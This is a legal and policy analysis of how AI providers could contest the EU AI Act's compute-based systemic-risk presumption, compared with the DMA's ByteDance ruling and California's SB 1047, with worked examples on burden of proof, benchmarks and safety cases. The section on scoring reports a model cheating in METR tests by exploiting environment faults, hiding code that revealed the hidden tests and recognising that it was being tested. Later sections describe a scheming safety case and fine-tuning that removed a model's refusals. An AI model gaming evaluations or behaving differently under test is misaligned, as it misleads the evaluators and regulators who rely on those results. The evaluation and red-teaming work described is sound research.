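The General Court based its standard on two words in Article 3(5) of the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". The Commission added "manifestly" in its guidelines, which do not bind providers. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees, the DMA standard will rest mainly on "manifestly", which Article 52 lacks, and a provider could argue that the Commission's standard for AI models is too strict.

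That argument could backfire. Article 52(2) also requires the provider's arguments to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Because no market investigation follows, a court might decide that the provider must prove this in full, which is harder than calling the presumption into question. The two laws are worded similarly enough to make the ByteDance judgment persuasive, but it doesn't settle which reading is right.

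The restriction on new evidence could transfer more easily, because both laws require a company to file its arguments with its notification. But it would be much harsher for AI providers, because a platform notifies the Commission about users it already has, while an AI provider may have to file before training begins. If the finished model performs much worse than predicted, its test results will be new evidence, and a court following ByteDance could refuse to consider them. The General Court allowed an exception where a company is responding to a point it could not comment on earlier. An AI provider would have a good argument for a wider exception, since it could not have tested the model before training it.

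### User numbers and capabilities

The DMA's figures measure what the law is meant to identify much more directly than training compute does. A service with 125 million users reaches 125 million people, and the only question is how much businesses depend on it. Training compute measures what went into a model, not what it can do. There should therefore be more genuine exceptions among models above the AI Act's threshold than among platforms above the DMA's. But those exceptions are harder to prove, because a provider has to measure or predict capabilities, while Microsoft could compare user figures.

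How far a model is behind the leader is also harder to measure than it is for a search engine. Bing was 25 times smaller than Google Search, but test scores do not give a meaningful ratio of this kind. Suppose the leading model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 60 per cent. The weaker model has two-thirds as many correct answers but four times as many errors. Neither figure shows whether it is far enough behind to lack high-impact capabilities.

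Exceeding the threshold by a given multiple is also weaker evidence for an AI model than for a platform. TikTok's 125 million users, 2.8 times the threshold, counted heavily against it. A model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the AI Act's threshold by the same multiple, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had used more than three times that much compute by February 2025. If the Commission gave the two multiples equal weight, it would overestimate the model's capabilities.

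An AI provider's argument that equally capable models are already available closely resembles ByteDance's failed argument about users with several accounts. Most leading models have equally capable rivals, so the provider needs evidence that distinguishes its own model from the others.

ICLE, a think tank, argues that the factors the Commission can use to designate a company below the DMA's thresholds may not be enough to release one above them. The AI Act creates a similar imbalance, because the Commission can cite a large number of users when it designates a model, but a small number does not by itself show that a powerful model is safe.

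The General Court refused to take a static view of TikTok's size because the service was growing fast. An AI model, by contrast, can be overtaken by newer models even if it doesn't change. The DMA nevertheless deals with change better. The Commission can reconsider a designation whenever the facts change substantially, and it must review gatekeepers at least every three years. In April 2025 it ended the designation of Meta's Marketplace after finding that the service had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The provider of an overtaken model above the compute threshold has no equivalent procedure.

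Outsiders can also challenge a successful claim more easily under the DMA than under the AI Act. Wolters Kluwer reports that Opera, a rival browser maker, has challenged the decisions not to designate Microsoft's services in the General Court. Under the AI Act, such decisions can stay unpublished, so a competitor or safety group might never learn about them.

Court review may come too late to help an AI provider. Even with an expedited procedure, the General Court took eight months to decide ByteDance's case, and it refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. The Advocate General's opinion came more than three years after the designation. If training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year, the largest training runs will use about 85 times as much compute after three years. By then, a ruling on whether a model matched the leading models when its provider notified the Commission would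 have little practical value for that model, although it could still guide later cases.

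## Who has to prove what, and how should the burden be set?

An AI provider that contests systemic-risk status must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. ByteDance was in much the same position when it lost its case over TikTok because it had not supplied enough proof. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model was exempt, and most of its duties would have ended at once. The state could have undone a mistaken exemption only by showing in court that it was unreasonable.

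Overwhelming evidence ought to settle a case the same way under either law. The burden of persuasion matters when the evidence is balanced.

| Stage | Situation | Who loses if the evidence is balanced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | EU: a provider contests the compute presumption | The provider, on the better reading | The duties continue |
| Before release | SB 1047: a developer considers certifying its model | The developer, if it applies the test honestly | It does not certify, though nobody could have stopped it |
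| After release | EU: the Commission considers designating a model on its own initiative | The Commission | The model stays free of the duties |
| After release | EU: a provider asks for reassessment of a designated model | The provider | The designation stands |
| After release | SB 1047: the Attorney General challenges an exemption | The state | The exemption stands |

The AI Act's wording leaves some doubt about the first row. In the text the European Commission publishes, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. If the arguments are thorough and well documented but leave the matter evenly balanced, Article 52(3) requires the Commission neither to reject nor to accept them. The Commission's guidelines give the provider "the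 burden of adducing evidence", which a common-law lawyer would read as only the burden of production. The better reading is still that the provider loses an evenly balanced case, because Article 52(2) calls for it to "demonstrate" its claim and treats success as exceptional.

It is also unclear who must prove what if the Commission reopens an exemption. The model's compute would still be over the threshold, so the provider would probably have to make its case again.

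Under California's bill, evenly balanced evidence would not have amounted to reasonable assurance, so a developer should not have certified its model on that basis. If it had certified anyway, the state would have had to prove in court that the model had a hazardous capability and that the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or weakness in its tests. The bill did not spell out this burden. A party that sues normally has to prove its case, although courts sometimes make whoever claims an exemption prove that it applies.

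### Weighing the two mistakes

A decision about an exemption can go wrong in two ways. It can keep the duties on a harmless model, which wastes money, or lift them from a dangerous one, which exposes the public to harm. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, N the cost of needless duties and M the cost of missing a dangerous model. Exempting the model has an expected cost of p × M, and keeping the duties has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. An exemption is therefore the cheaper choice only if

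p × M < (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p / (1 − p) < N / M

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the odds that the model is dangerous. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider has already run the tests for its application and that its remaining duties would cost €5 million. Suppose also that, if the model is dangerous, lifting the duties raises the chance of a €100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The cost of missing a dangerous model, M, is then 0.01 × €100 billion, or €1 billion. M is much smaller than the cost of the disaster because it counts only the harm that the duties would have prevented.

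With these figures, N / M is 0.005, so the regulator should exempt the model only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 200. If one in five models of this kind is dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the evidence has to reduce them by a factor of 50. This requires test results that a harmless model is at least 50 times as likely to produce as a dangerous one. If harmless models pass the tests 95 per cent of the time, dangerous models must pass no more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

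The answer depends heavily on the assumed harm:

| Cost of missing a dangerous model | Exempt only if the odds of danger are below | Equivalent probability | Evidence needed, starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 500 to 1 |
| €1 billion | 0.005 | 0.5% | 50 to 1 |
| €100 million | 0.05 | 4.8% | 5 to 1 |
| €20 million | 0.25 | 20% | None |

If the harm were €100 million, the same tests would be good enough as long as dangerous models passed them no more than 19 per cent of the time. Two reasonable officials who disagree about the size of the harm could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same results.

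They would still agree on who should bear the burden. If nobody produces any evidence, exempting the model has an expected cost of €200 million when the harm is €1 billion, and €20 million when it is €100 million. Keeping the duties has an expected cost of €4 million in both cases. Without evidence, the provider should therefore lose unless exempting a dangerous model would cost less than €20 million. Estimates of the harm can vary widely without changing who should bear the burden, but they have a larger effect on the right standard of proof.

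### Comparison with the standards courts use

The same reasoning helps explain the standards of proof in ordinary law. In a civil case about money, wrongly awarding €10,000 is about as bad as wrongly refusing it, so the court sides with whoever is more likely to be right. On criminal law, the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when it is at least 91 per cent sure of guilt.

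If regulating a harmless model costs €5 million and exempting a harmful one costs €1 billion, the second mistake is 200 times as costly, and the regulator should be 99.5 per cent sure that a model is harmless before exempting it. If exempting a harmful model costs only €100 million, 95 per cent is enough. Both percentages are far above the ordinary civil standard. California's bill could have accommodated either, because it put no number on its test of reasonable assurance.

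A regulator could not apply this formula directly to each model, because nobody can estimate p or M with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues face the same difficulty with limits on acceptable risk, so they recommend using those limits to help choose capability thresholds and then basing decisions mainly on the thresholds. Lawmakers or the Commission could similarly use rough cost estimates to decide how demanding the tests should be, publish the pass marks, and judge each model by its results. This would also stop officials from adjusting their estimate of the harm to get the answer they preferred.

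The calculation can also differ by duty. Suppose reporting serious incidents costs a provider €50,000 and, for a dangerous model, prevents an expected €100 million of harm. Lifting that duty would be justified only if the odds of danger were below 0.0005, a tenth of the threshold for the whole package at €1 billion. Cheap duties are rarely worth removing, which supports California's decision to keep incident reporting for exempt models.

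The evidence required also depends on timing. While a model is in training, the public is exposed mainly to theft of the model and to misuse inside the company. If needless duties at this stage cost €1 million and missing a dangerous model costs €20 million, the odds that the model is dangerous need only be below 0.05, and evidence of 5 to 1 is enough. A forecast might therefore justify a temporary exemption during training but not a lasting one after release. Both laws, however, generally let an exemption based on forecasts continue after release.

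### How many models would have a plausible claim?

Models given the same starting probability of 20 per cent can differ greatly. A model just behind the leaders is more likely to be dangerous than one two years out of date, and many models over the EU threshold are a long way behind.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33. The largest is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok-3, and 19 of the 25 used less than a tenth of that. Nine used less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would help their providers contest the presumption because the Commission considers how far a model is over the threshold.

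However, compute is a poor guide to who is behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was among the leading models when Anthropic released it in February 2025, took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model, took 5.0 × 10²⁵. By compute, the older and weaker model looks closer to the frontier. Epoch AI also inferred many of the figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so some of the nine models may not be over the threshold.

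*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models in later years by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 per cent range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10²⁶. For the end of 2028, it is 165 above 10²⁵ (103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶.

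The same forecast has two models above 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, so the 53 of the 77 models (69 per cent) below 10²⁶ would have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest. By the end of 2028, when the forecast has three models above 10²⁸, 138 of the 165 models (84 per cent) would have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest.

Most of these models could not use their age as an argument, because the Commission compares a model with the leaders at the time of notification. The number of likely contests depends on how many models are already behind when they are new. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Subtracting those from all the new models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a rough answer:

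| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest | Further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 | 8 (36%) |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 | 17 (53%) |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 | 24 (60%) |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 | 33 (69%) |

On these figures, about 17 models released in 2026 would have had a plausible claim, and about twice as many would in 2028. The 90 per cent range for models near the largest run in 2026 is wide, at 6 to 29, and differences between median forecasts are only approximate. The count may be too high, because some models will never reach the EU market and some that are far behind on compute will perform well thanks to efficient training. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify other companies' models, which may also have to notify the Commission.

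Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow quickly while the number near the frontier hardly changes. It puts the number of notable models above the higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, at about 30 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of about 10 and 80, and at more than 200 by the start of 2030. But its median scenario has only 11 new models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

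One common legal ground for a presumption is that the presumed fact is usually true. Courts presume that a properly mailed letter arrived because most such letters do. A presumption that models over a compute threshold are among the most advanced loses this ground when more than half of the new models over the threshold are well behind the leaders. It then has to rest on other grounds, such as the provider's better access to the evidence and the serious harm that could result from missing a dangerous model.

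It also makes a single standard of proof less sensible. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 17 models further behind are dangerous, and 50 per cent of the 15 near the frontier. With a harm of €1 billion, a model further behind needs evidence of about 11 to 1, while one near the frontier needs 200 to 1. A regulator that used the average for all 32 models, about 26 per cent, would require about 71 to 1 for every model, which is too strict for the safer group and too lenient for the riskier one.

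### When being behind stops being reassuring

All of this assumes that a model less capable than the leading ones is less likely to be dangerous, which is only partly true. If the leading models of 2027 can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a model released in 2029 with the same abilities might still have a good case for an exemption under the EU's relative definition.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no reason to treat large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since weaker models can cause the same harm. They also point out that a smaller system built deep into critical infrastructure may matter more than a very large model that few institutions use.

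The relative definition has some merit, because defences can improve while a model stays the same. For example, software companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to adapt among the reasons a compute threshold might move up or down over time. But adaptation is much slower for biological weapons. Where adaptation is slow, a provider should have to show that its model falls below a fixed level of capability, as well as below the leading models. The AI Act does not require this, although the Commission can still separately designate a model that trails the leading ones but exceeds such a level.

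### Who holds the information?

The usual argument for putting the burden on the developer is that the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does. It chose the training data, designed the model and can run small experiments to predict how the full version will perform. The Commission often receives the notification before there is a model to test.

The burden of proof also affects how much providers test their models. If the Commission had to prove that a model was dangerous, a provider could improve its chances by running fewer tests, because any test might produce evidence against it. When the provider has the burden, failing to test counts against it, and a provider with good results has reason to submit them. This fits one of the two main purposes Heim and Koessler see in compute thresholds, which is to make companies invest enough in understanding the risks of their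 models.

However, a provider's better access to information justifies only the burden of production. Once the provider has handed over its data, methods and all its test results, the Commission knows roughly as much as the provider does. Any remaining doubt comes from the limits of testing, and the provider can't resolve it any better than the Commission can. It would then be odd to rule against the provider because it holds information it has already shared.

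The burden of persuasion therefore needs a separate justification. One is that the two mistakes differ in how much harm they do. Another is that the Commission can rarely be certain that it has seen every unfavourable result. Critics of the ByteDance judgment object to reversing the burden because it limits a company's rights of defence. That objection is strongest in proceedings for a fine, where the company faces punishment. A provider that loses a contest over systemic-risk status has to meet safety duties without having been found guilty of anything.

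### Proving a negative

Developers object that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous ability. Even after a thousand failed attempts to make it write working attack code, the next prompt might succeed. If the law demanded certainty, no model would qualify for an exemption.

Neither law demands full certainty. The California bill expressly did not require it, and the General Court accepted in ByteDance's case that a company need not take unrealistic steps to rebut a presumption. The objection is also weaker against the EU's main test, because a provider can use comparative results to show that its model scores well below the leading models. Showing that an advanced model poses no systemic risk is much harder, and closer to the task of a developer in California.

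Low scores on general benchmarks are easier to prove than the absence of dangerous capabilities, but they are less informative. A model that scores poorly could still be useful to an attacker. Instead of requiring developers to prove that a model has no dangerous capabilities, a workable law can set a limited list of claims, each with a test and a pass mark. One such claim might be that the model could not complete specified tasks, with specified tools, after a specified amount of effort to bring out its abilities. The developer would then have to prove only what happened in the tests, and the regulator would be responsible for choosing them. The value of the results would depend on the quality of the testing.

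### Small firms

Gathering evidence costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose contesting the presumption costs €500,000 and success would save €5 million in duties. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. A company with billions in revenue can easily take that risk. A start-up with €2 million left in the bank might be unable to, even with a 50 per cent chance of success, and would then have to meet the full duties even if its model was harmless.

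Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing and better training methods to bring less wealthy developers over any fixed threshold, so the problem will probably grow.

Small firms should have a cheaper way to prove their case, but the standard of proof should stay the same, because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever trained it. The AI Office could publish a standard set of tests, run them itself on a small provider's model, or pay an outside laboratory to do so. If that cut the cost of contesting the presumption from €500,000 to €50,000, the start-up could afford to try, and the Commission would get results it trusted more than the provider's own.

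### A cautious regulator

An official who exempts a model that later contributes to a disaster may lose their career, while one who keeps the duties on a harmless model will probably face complaints only from the provider. Officials therefore have reason to be more cautious than the harm to society justifies. If an official treats missing a dangerous model as ten times as bad as it is, the evidence needed in the earlier example rises from 50:1 to 500:1. Few providers could produce evidence that strong, so a burden that looked reasonable on paper would lead to almost automatic refusal.

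Ten of the twelve contested services avoided designation under the Digital Markets Act, which suggests that the Commission isn't always cautious about granting exemptions. But that record may be a poor guide to how it will treat AI models, because officials could be blamed for exempting a model that was later used in a biological attack, and exempting Microsoft's search engine carried no such risk.

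The duty to give reasons offers some protection, because a court can strike down a refusal that has no basis in the evidence. A cautious official can also delay instead of refusing, and Article 52 sets no deadline. Under the EU treaties, a company can sue the Commission for failing to act, but it must first formally call on the Commission to decide and then wait two months.

A fixed deadline for the Commission would work better, provided a missed deadline did not automatically exempt the model. With a 20 per cent chance of danger and a harm of €1 billion, automatic exemption would have an expected cost of €200 million for each model the Commission was too busy to examine. Treating silence as a refusal would keep the duties in place and give the provider a decision it could challenge in court. The Commission would also need more staff. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models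 could strain regulators' capacity, and overworked officials can mistakenly exempt dangerous models or refuse to exempt safe ones.

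## What evidence could show that a model over the line lacks the capabilities the law fears?

The EU's main test requires a provider to show that its model is behind the most advanced models. California's test required a developer to have reasonable assurance that its model could not enable any of the listed harms, regardless of what other models could do, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

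The two tests also tolerate different errors. Suppose a benchmark brings out only 80 per cent of what any model can do. The ranking of the models is still right, so the relative test still works, but the absolute test may pass a dangerous model. But the relative test needs reliable results for competitors' models as well as the provider's own, while the absolute test needs only the provider's model and a pass mark that somebody has to justify.

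### Forecasts before training

A provider that contests the presumption before training has to rely on forecasts, usually from a scaling analysis. The provider trains several small models with the data and methods it plans to use, measures each one, and extends the trend to the full training run.

Suppose two small models, trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, score 30 and 40 per cent on a benchmark, a gain of 10 points for a tenfold increase in compute. The planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 120 times as much compute as the second model, or 2.08 more tenfold increases. At the same rate of gain, the forecast score is 40 + 2.08 × 10, or about 61 per cent.

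Small errors grow quickly in this calculation. If each measured score could be wrong by 2 points, the true gain per step could be from 6 to 14 points, and the forecast from 50 to 71 per cent. The provider could narrow the range by training a larger trial model, but a trial at a tenth of full size would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

The straight line may also be wrong, because a model's ability at a particular task can improve slowly for a long time and then jump, even when its prediction error falls smoothly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) calls the prediction of capabilities from scaling laws "still elusive" and recommends it only as part of a broader assessment.

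Even a rough forecast can be enough for the relative test if the model trails the leaders by a wide margin. If the leading models already score 90 per cent, a model forecast to score between 50 and 71 per cent is clearly behind. Forecasts are much less useful for the absolute test, because small models may fail every attempt at a dangerous task, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack, leaving the provider with no trend to extrapolate.

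### Comparison with a reference model

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that its model will be no more capable than a reference model. Both California's advance exemption and the EU's code of practice allow this kind of comparison. The reference model already exists, so outsiders can test it and see whether anyone has misused it.

In a chain of such comparisons, measurement errors alone can cause the drift that California's wording allowed. Suppose the first model scores 150 on a capability index and a comparison can miss a difference of 2 points. A second model with a true score of 152 could then qualify as no more capable than the first, and a third at 154 could qualify by comparison with the second. The fifth newly exempt model could be at 160, 10 points above the original.

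Ten points is a large difference on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At that pace, ten points is nearly eight months of frontier progress.

The errors are unlikely to be random, because a model is more likely to qualify when its tests understate its ability. The errors that get into the chain therefore tend to point the same way. If they were random, they would partly cancel out, and five errors with a typical size of 2 points would usually add up to about 2 × √5, or 4.5 points. A regulator can prevent the drift by comparing every new model with the original reference, which keeps the error at 2 points however many models qualify.

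OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in 2025 when deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and with the best open models from other developers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

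On biology tests, gpt-oss scored "within noise or marginally above" the best of the other open models. That was a reasonable argument for one release, but if a series of releases were justified this way, small gains in capability could accumulate. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because o3's abilities have not changed since OpenAI assessed them.

### General benchmarks after training

Once the model exists, general benchmarks are the most direct evidence for the relative test. The European Commission expects to use delegated acts to specify tools and methods for measuring high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote their proposal as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

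They would combine several benchmarks into one score. Their worked example uses MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the top difficulty level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation among models. With results from more than 30 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained

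Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

where each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator would then choose a reference model on the border of high-impact capabilities. For illustration they used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which scores 0.99.

Suppose a model gets 68 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 42 on GPQA-diamond, 50 on MATH and 85 on HumanEval. Its score is 1.77 + 1.37 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25 = 0.72, which is below the border. If the Commission raised the MATH result to 65 per cent by prompting the model better, the score would be 1.07 and the model would be over it. A provider with a model close to the border therefore needs to show that its testers made a serious effort to bring out what the model can do (good elicitation).

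The proposal also lets clearly weaker models skip most of the testing. In its example, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next step uses GPQA-diamond and MATH, with pass marks of 40 and 45 per cent, and only models that pass both steps take the more expensive tests. A small firm with a mediocre model could therefore settle cheaply whether it has the capabilities of concern.

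Because the relative test depends only on differences between models, Hobbhahn and colleagues do not require the best possible elicitation. This is sensible if everyone uses the same method. The comparison would be misleading if a provider ran its own model with a plain prompt but used a competitor's score obtained with tools and many attempts.

A relative test also becomes less informative when leading models approach the maximum score. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of that maximum. If the leaders score 99 per cent and the provider's model scores 95, the gap looks small even if the models differ greatly on harder tasks, so a provider whose model is much less capable may struggle to show it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was already saturated and that MMLU-Pro might be close,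 and they recommended replacing benchmarks and updating the border every six months.

Cheap tests are also imprecise. To limit costs, the proposal would use only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a modest gap between two models' scores could easily be due to chance.

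The European Commission (2025) describes wider concerns about benchmarks from its own researchers, who reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. The main weakness of the absolute test is that a model with low general scores can still have a dangerous speciality.

### When the ranking depends on the scoring

A dispute over how to score a test can matter more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

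GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

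| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator applying a relative test could therefore have classed the model as either a follower or a leader, depending on the scoring rule.

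METR usually gives a model no credit for a task it cheats on, which favors a provider seeking an exemption. That rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do the work properly. But finding a fault in a test system and extracting hidden code from it are hacking skills. Under an absolute test for cyberattacks, a regulator should treat successful cheating as evidence of capability, even if the model fails the original task.

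If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered. Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI chose to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests. Lena describes this as a choice between overstating a capability and missing it, and proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers have to disclose such choices.

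OpenAI's rule is the right one for an exemption claim. On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to comply, so a regulator that counted refusals as failures would have seen no capability. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and improved its biology skills, it scored higher than the human experts.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, deliberately or not, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than the same score from a model that cannot distinguish tests from ordinary use.

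METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The Commission could combine several kinds of evidence in the same way, but it would have to check where each came from. In METR's case, OpenAI supplied the other benchmark results, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

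### The inability argument

For the absolute test, a developer can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Other safety-critical industries already use this method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, in which the developer argues that its model is incapable of causing serious harm. This argument suits an exemption because it does not rely on safeguards, which the Commission does not accept as grounds for exemption.

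Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and supports it in four steps:

1. **Describe how the harm could happen.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer covers at least the least demanding scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
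2. **Choose tasks that can stand in for the real attack.** Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Ideally, the developer also measures how well people at different skill levels do without the model, which gives it a pass mark.
3. **Test the model.** The developer can let the model work alone, let it work with some human help, or give it to people and measure their improvement. The results should show that an unskilled person with the model still performs worse than a beginner in cybersecurity.
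4. **Show that the testers tried hard enough.** They should improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune the model until further effort brings little gain.

Suppose unskilled people solve 10 per cent of the exercises, beginners in cybersecurity solve 40 per cent, and unskilled people with the model solve 18 per cent. The model helps a little, but it does not bring an unskilled attacker up to the beginners' level. The developer would then argue that the model adds no unacceptable risk in this scenario and repeat the process for the other scenarios.

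Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", their term for reasons the argument might fail. Testers may choose tasks that the model does badly, perhaps under commercial pressure. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer doesn't think to test for them. A hostile state may also have a private collection of software flaws and use it to fine-tune the model better than the testers could. The template allows for attackers getting more out of the model than the testers did, mainly by setting a cautious pass mark. In the example, the developer might have to show a result below 25 per cent instead of 40.

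The conclusion is less certain than any single step. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four steps, and errors in them are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is only 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident overall, it needs about 98.7 per cent confidence in each step. The earlier cost calculation, which used illustrative figures, required 95 to 99.5 per cent certainty that a model was harmless. An inability argument is therefore much more convincing for a model that falls far short of every pass mark than for one that narrowly misses them.

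The choice of scenarios is particularly open to dispute. Goemans and colleagues start with unskilled attackers, but Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to work on a larger scale. A model that is little use to a beginner could still save an expert weeks of routine work. A developer would need a separate test for this kind of help, such as one measuring how much faster experts work with the model.

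Outside reviewers have found similar gaps in a published case. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth skills of the best humans to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

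*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the claim about stealth by citing two accidents that involved none. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. A model with access to important systems might therefore cause severe harm without the ability that Google DeepMind tested.

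The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, or how long it would remain valid. They noted that developers deliberately improve many of the abilities that the model must lack for such a case to hold. An exemption application should therefore specify the version and tools it covers and the results that would invalidate it.

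The review took about four person-months. If the Commission did equally thorough reviews of the 17 models released in 2026 that might have a plausible claim, it would need 68 person-months, or nearly six people for a year. That is feasible, but each review would cover only one kind of risk.

### Fine-tuning by experts

The strongest evidence about a finished model comes from skilled people who try to make it dangerous. Wallace and colleagues tried this on gpt-oss before its release. They assumed a technically expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

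They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to answer specialist questions, find errors in laboratory instructions, and use a web browser more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

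In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It performed about as well as o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions. Since o3 was below OpenAI's High level, these results supported the decision to release the model.

This approach partly answers the AI Alliance's objection to California's exemption, because a legislator can specify the skills and budget of the outside experts whose changes to the model a developer must consider.

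The experiment is also relevant to a provider that leaves dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found little difference in biology. A description of the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least when the provider has reduced the material but not removed it.

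Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities and overstated how much gpt-oss added. A cautious regulator could accept that error, because it makes the new model look more dangerous by comparison, but should not accept a test in which the developer fine-tunes the reference model and not its own.

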